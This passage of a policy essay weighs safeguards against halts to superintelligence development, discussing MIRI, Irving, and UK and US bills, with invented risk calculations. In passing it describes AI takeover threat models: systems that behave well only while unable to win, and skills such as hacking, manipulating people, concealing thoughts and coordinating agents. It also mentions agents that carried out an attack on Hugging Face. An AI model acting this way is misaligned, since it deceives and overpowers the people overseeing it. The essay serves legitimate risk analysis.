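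The most direct way to reject the argument is to deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough, because all safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and preventing every disaster takes more precision than causing one. Even if AI's powers to protect and to harm stayed balanced on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually if AI becomes more powerful without limit, but they don't show that failure is certain within a limited period or that nobody can stop AI from becoming more powerful.

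The second premise stops applying once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. A climber high enough to die from a fall gains nothing by falling sooner. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI could do things worse than extinction, such as torturing people forever. But if the concern is extinction, a safeguard that delays failure from then on doesn't make the failure worse, and it gives people more years of life and time to find something better.

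The third premise is plausible for some safeguards and false for others. Training that makes a model reliable also makes it easier to sell, and the income pays for a more powerful successor. Cappelen and colleagues point out that seemingly safe AI will attract more funding. Other safeguards slow development, as OpenAI's monitoring and training pauses did.

The argument also relies on the severity of the first failure, which can be a misleading measure of overall harm. In an example from the paper, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack 15 times as deadly but lowers total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Leaving AI unsafe so that it fails early makes sense only if the early failure prevents a larger one later. A fall returns a climber to the ground, but an AI disaster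 would leave the other models as capable as before unless people shut them down.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that the later failures would be milder too if people left out the safeguards each time. They also doubt that people would learn enough from one disaster to prevent the next. But if people learn that little, an early failure is unlikely to stop development, which weakens the case for letting one happen.

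They do accept that some safeguards could be worth having, such as handles fixed to the cliff, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. They suggest their argument might support restricting computer hardware or banning certain kinds of AI research. Limiting how powerful AI may become avoids the problem with chalk because it keeps the climber closer to the ground.

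## The case for halting, and the risk a halt leaves

People who want a halt think developers are on course to build superintelligence before they know how to make it safe. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others support a halt although they think the risk is much lower than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

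### No second attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method stops working once an AI can overpower people, because weaker systems may have behaved well only because they could not win. The first system that could win would be the first real test of the safeguards, and if they failed, nobody would be left to improve them.

MIRI's research scientists believe that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would lead to "an unprecedented catastrophe" (*The Problem*, 2024). In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) limits the claim to systems built with anything like current techniques, and says everyone's death is the most likely outcome but not certain. He adds that a weaker view, that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% risk of extinction, has become mainstream among AI researchers.

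Irreversibility is a reason for caution even at that lower figure. A government that waits can still allow AI if it later learns that AI is safe, but extinction cannot be undone. To use invented numbers, suppose the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 40%, and ten years of research would reveal which. Going ahead now carries an average risk of 21%. If the government waits and proceeds only if the answer is 2%, the average risk from AI is 1%.

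That advantage comes entirely from what people learn while they wait. If they learned nothing from the research, the government would face the same 21% gamble ten years later, and many people would have died without the medicine that AI might have provided.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence now, without waiting for clearer signs of danger such as another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). Sobel, the Labour MP behind a British bill to ban superintelligence, warns that there may not be many more warning shots. July's attack on Hugging Face was a useful warning partly because the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, and a more capable system might give no such warning.

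### Irving's 50% estimate

Geoffrey Irving has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He does not claim the figure is precise. It reflects several fundamental debates about AI that researchers have not settled, and he expects them to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants to pause development now.

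Irving believes a superintelligent system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone. *Media Monitor* (2026) lists them as hacking, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. Irving says AI companies deliberately train for capabilities very close to these. The four skills might well be enough for a takeover, but killing everyone would take more, such as a weapon that people had been persuaded to build.

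Unsettled debates do not by themselves justify an estimate of 50%. Suppose there are two independent open questions, each equally likely to have a good or a bad answer. If one good answer is enough for humanity to survive, the risk is 25%, but if survival requires both, the risk is 75%. Irving's estimate therefore depends on his judgement of how the answers would combine to affect the risk. His case for a pause would be about as strong if his estimate were 25%.

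His other claim, that the answers will come too late, matters more. It supports a halt if research on existing models could settle the debates, but not before the race produces superintelligence. If only superintelligence could settle them, a halt that lasted until they were settled would never end.

### How far the risk is above any limit

A supporter of a halt can accept that safeguards reduce the risk and still argue that they don't reduce it enough. Evan Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year is a hundred times the British limit on risk to the public. If better safeguards cut that risk by nine-tenths, it would still be ten times the limit. Russell's limit is 10,000 times stricter than the British one.

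The superforecasters' estimate, about 1 in 20,000 a year, is below the British limit, so a sceptic can reject the argument by rejecting Hubinger's number. But the sceptic has to be very confident. Someone who gives Hubinger's figure only a 10% chance of being right, and the superforecasters' figure 90%, should put the yearly risk at

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.005% ≈ 0.1%

which is ten times the limit.

These comparisons suggest that the present course is unacceptable, but they do not show that a halt would be acceptable. The British limits were made for sites such as chemical works, where closing the plant removes most of the danger. A halt to AI development would leave the chips, the published research and the existing models, along with people who want to continue the work.

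### The burden of proof

When nobody can show whether a system is safe, the developer may continue if critics must prove danger, but must stop if it has to prove safety. An article in the magazine Nautilus argues that developers should have to prove safety, and objects that companies such as OpenAI released their tools without having to do so. Drug companies and nuclear operators already need approval before they can sell a medicine or start a reactor.

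AI companies once accepted part of this burden voluntarily. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and says none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to honour those promises. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some training in August, though it decided by itself when to resume. Bilge and Miotti's post *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous.

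ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the British Parliament, would write the burden into criminal law. Recklessly risking the development of superintelligence would be an offence, and a court would presume a substantial risk if someone's work had materially improved certain dangerous AI skills. The draft in effect rejects partial safeguards for superintelligence, because a court weighing recklessness would give no credit for extra precautions meant to manage its risks rather than prevent it.

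A burden of proof also needs a standard of proof. Nobody can prove that a powerful system will never cause extinction, so a demand for certainty amounts to a ban. A halt is also a risky policy, so its supporters should have to show that it would leave less risk than the alternatives. Developers create the hazard and profit from it, which is a good reason to make them prove their case first, but a government should still compare the total risk under each policy.

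### What campaigners and lawmakers propose

The main proposals differ in what they would halt and when they would let it resume.

| Proposal | What it would halt | Enforcement | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | None specified | When there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| MIRI's draft international agreement, November 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Tracking of AI chips and checks on their use | When development can continue without the danger |
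| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US), pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | Up to 20 years in prison | When a new federal department is fully staffed and has set rules |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US), ban | Superintelligence, and systems with "precursor" traits | Up to 20 years in prison | Never |
| ControlAI's draft bill (UK) | Superintelligence and automated AI research | Up to life in prison, and fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater | No end date |

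All of these would apply from the start, or soon after governments adopted them, whereas companies' own policies take effect once a model crosses a capability threshold.

MIRI's draft is the most international. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs. Because the members would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and verify what each country uses them for. They would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect.

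Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, introduced the American bill in September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats people at most cognitive tasks or one able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, and that the government would have to seek international agreements. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists a "corporate death penalty" among the punishments and compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing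 nuclear weapons.

Sanders had already tried a different approach in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop data centre construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. That would limit the supply of computing power, but developers could keep training models in existing data centres.

ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. It covers any AI able to seriously damage British security by overpowering or evading the government, the armed forces, the police or the intelligence services. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft concentrates on warning signs. It names four skills, each of which counts only if the AI can exercise it without meaningful human direction:

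- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into serious harm
- acquiring money
- developing dangerous technology, such as weapons

Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills. Suppliers named by the government would have to record who uses their computing power, how much and for what. Inspectors could test a model without letting the company watch, which would make it harder for the company to train its next model to pass.

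None of this is law. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* (Out-Law News) notes that private members' bills, like the one Sobel introduced on 8 September, very rarely succeed. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the bill, but that the government refused. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were open to narrower measures on national security. *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (ABC News, 2026) describes the American bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of AI companies had endorsed it.

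### Pauses, conditional halts and permanent bans

A fixed pause ends on a set date, whatever people have learned by then. A 2023 open letter, for example, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. A short pause is easy to verify and to agree on, but developers can wait it out.

A conditional halt is only as strong as the condition for ending it. The pause in the American bill ends when a department has staff and rules, which officials could achieve within a year or two without anyone learning how to control superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence requires scientific consensus instead. That fits the purpose of a halt better, but researchers now disagree so widely that they may never reach consensus, and the halt would then become a permanent ban.

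A permanent ban would avoid the risk of restarting development, but every later generation would have to enforce it, and people would give up whatever good a safe superintelligence could do.

### Secret projects and states that defect

Opponents say that a halt would stop only the people who obey it, and the history of arms control gives them some support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections, and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. But training a frontier model is harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors who knew where the chips were could probably find a large project today.

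They might not be able to in ten years. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, mentioned earlier, algorithmic efficiency triples. After five years at that rate, developers could get the same result with 1/243 of the computing. A model that now takes 10^25 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^22, far below the American bill's threshold. Banning research would slow this progress, which is one reason MIRI's draft covers research as well as chips. But ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, so governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspecting smaller sites.

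A state might also defect openly. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their worry is the same as the argument against one company pausing alone, except that the careless rival is China.

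Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no state can win the race, because superintelligence would kill the people who built it too. If every government believed this, a treaty would need little enforcement. It would be much harder to sustain if governments believed the risk was 10%. Suppose a state values a world under the treaty at 100, winning the race at 150 and extinction at 0 (invented numbers). By the break-even rule, it expects to gain from defecting whenever it believes the risk is below a third. Treaty supporters who give moderate estimates of the risk therefore need inspections and penalties strong enough to deter cheating.

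Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that people have governed before. The nuclear precedent is partly encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear states, and more than half a century later there are nine, far fewer than many people feared. The world has survived the four additional nuclear states, but if a single uncontrolled superintelligence were enough to kill everyone, an AI treaty with the same record would not prevent extinction.

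### Catching up after a halt

A halt could make the years after it more dangerous if the means to build AI keep accumulating. In Anthropic's example, factories continue making chips during a three-year pause, and the available computing power triples each year. When the pause ends, developers could train a model with 27 times as much computing power as before. They would lose the chance to learn from the models in between, and that chance is the main argument for continuing development.

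A fixed pause is the most exposed to this problem. A government could reduce the problem by limiting chips and data centres during the halt and raising the permitted size of training runs in stages afterwards. Both measures prolong the restrictions, so people who want development to resume would probably resist them.

### Power and lost benefits

An authority able to stop AI development anywhere would be very powerful. Under ControlAI's draft, the home secretary could issue an emergency order making a company stop using its systems even if it had broken no law, and could add to the list of dangerous AI skills. But Parliament would have to approve additions to the list, each emergency order would last at most six months, and the home secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing it. The draft's prohibitions would also bind the government, so it could not ban private superintelligence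 and then build its own. An international enforcer would need a similar rule, because a state that kept a secret project while inspecting everyone else's would gain the monopoly that people fear the race will produce.

A halt would also delay or forfeit the benefits of AI, and Bostrom's comparison of life-years makes that loss look large. Supporters answer that they want to stop only superintelligence and would leave useful tools alone. Casar said the American bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

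The wording of the bill makes this doubtful. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that it would ban any system with one of six precursor traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill's sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research. By their own account, then, the bill would make it illegal to develop, fund or possess models that people already use. The penalties would also apply to reckless violations. In November Casar suggested a narrower bill against AI that improves itself, which he thought might win some Republican support.

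A broad ban could slow safety research too. ControlAI's draft would make automated AI research a crime, and its definition includes developing methods for evaluating models. The draft would probably outlaw OpenAI's plan to use automated researchers to make later models safer, at least in Britain. People could still study existing models by hand, but they would take longer to find out whether it was safe to resume development.

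### The risk that remains under a halt

Let h be the chance that a halt holds until it ends as planned. If it holds, people still face other hazards, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and then the danger of building superintelligence afterwards. Call that combined risk R1. If the halt fails, a secret or defecting project builds superintelligence first, with risk R2. The total is

h × R1 + (1 − h) × R2

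The inputs that follow are invented. Suppose the halt has a 70% chance of holding. Other hazards carry a 2% risk during the halt and the restart carries 5%, which combine to about 7%. A failed halt leaves a risk of 25%, because the people who break it are likely to be in a hurry and unlikely to welcome outside evaluators. The total is then

0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 25% = 4.9% + 7.5% = 12.4%

Now let S be the risk if development continues under partial safeguards, counting the same hazards over the same period. The halt is better when its total is below S, which means that

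h > (R2 − S) / (R2 − R1)

If safeguards leave a 15% extinction risk, a halt is safer only if its chance of holding is above (25 − 15)/(25 − 7), or about 56%. At a 70% chance, the risk under a halt is 2.6 percentage points lower than under safeguards. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Total risk with the halt | Chance of holding needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 56% |
| Failed halt leaves 15% | 9.4% | Any |
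| Failed halt leaves 40% | 16.9% | 76% |
| Successful halt leaves 3% | 9.6% | 45% |
| Successful halt leaves 12% | 15.9% | 77% |
| Safeguards leave 10% | 12.4% | 83% |
| Safeguards leave 20% | 12.4% | 28% |

The comparison is most sensitive to the estimate of risk under safeguards. Lowering that estimate by one percentage point reduces the halt's advantage by one point, whereas an extra point of risk after a successful halt reduces it by 0.7 and an extra point after a failed halt by 0.3. If safeguards left a 12% risk instead of 15%, the halt would be the riskier option. A ten-point fall in the chance that the halt holds reduces its advantage by 1.8 points.

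For some people, the choice does not depend on how likely a halt is to hold. Anyone who thinks development under safeguards is at least as risky as a failed halt should support a halt even if it will probably fail, while anyone who thinks it is less risky than a successful halt should oppose one even if it is certain to hold. Irving is close to the first position. If development under safeguards carries a 50% risk, a failed halt 60% and a successful one 7%, a halt with at least a 19% chance of holding is the safer choice.

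### How long a halt should last

A longer halt gives researchers more time, but it is also more likely to be broken before it ends. In another invented example, a halt has a 2% chance of failing each year, and a failed halt again leaves a 25% risk. The risk of going ahead is 15% now and falls by a tenth with each year of research. The example leaves out other hazards.

| Length of halt | Chance that it holds | Risk from a failed halt | Risk from the restart | Total |
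|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 years | 90% | 2.4% | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| 12 years | 78% | 5.4% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| 20 years | 67% | 8.3% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 50 years | 36% | 15.9% | Under 0.1% | 15.9% |
| 100 years | 13% | 21.7% | Under 0.1% | 21.7% |

The best length for a halt here is about 12 years. A six-month pause would lower the total risk only to 14.3%, and a halt of more than about 45 years would be worse than no halt.

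Even a short halt helps only if research removes risk faster than weak enforcement adds it. In this example, each year of halt brings a 2% chance of ending up with a 25% risk instead of 15%, which adds 0.2 percentage points. Research therefore has to lower the 15% risk by more than 0.2 points a year, which is about 1.3% of its value. If research lowered it by only 1% of its value a year, a halt of any length would increase the overall risk.

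A permanent ban gains nothing from research, so it depends entirely on enforcement. If the ban had a 2% chance of failing each year, the extinction risk over a century would be about 22%. With a 0.1% chance each year, it would be about 2.4%.
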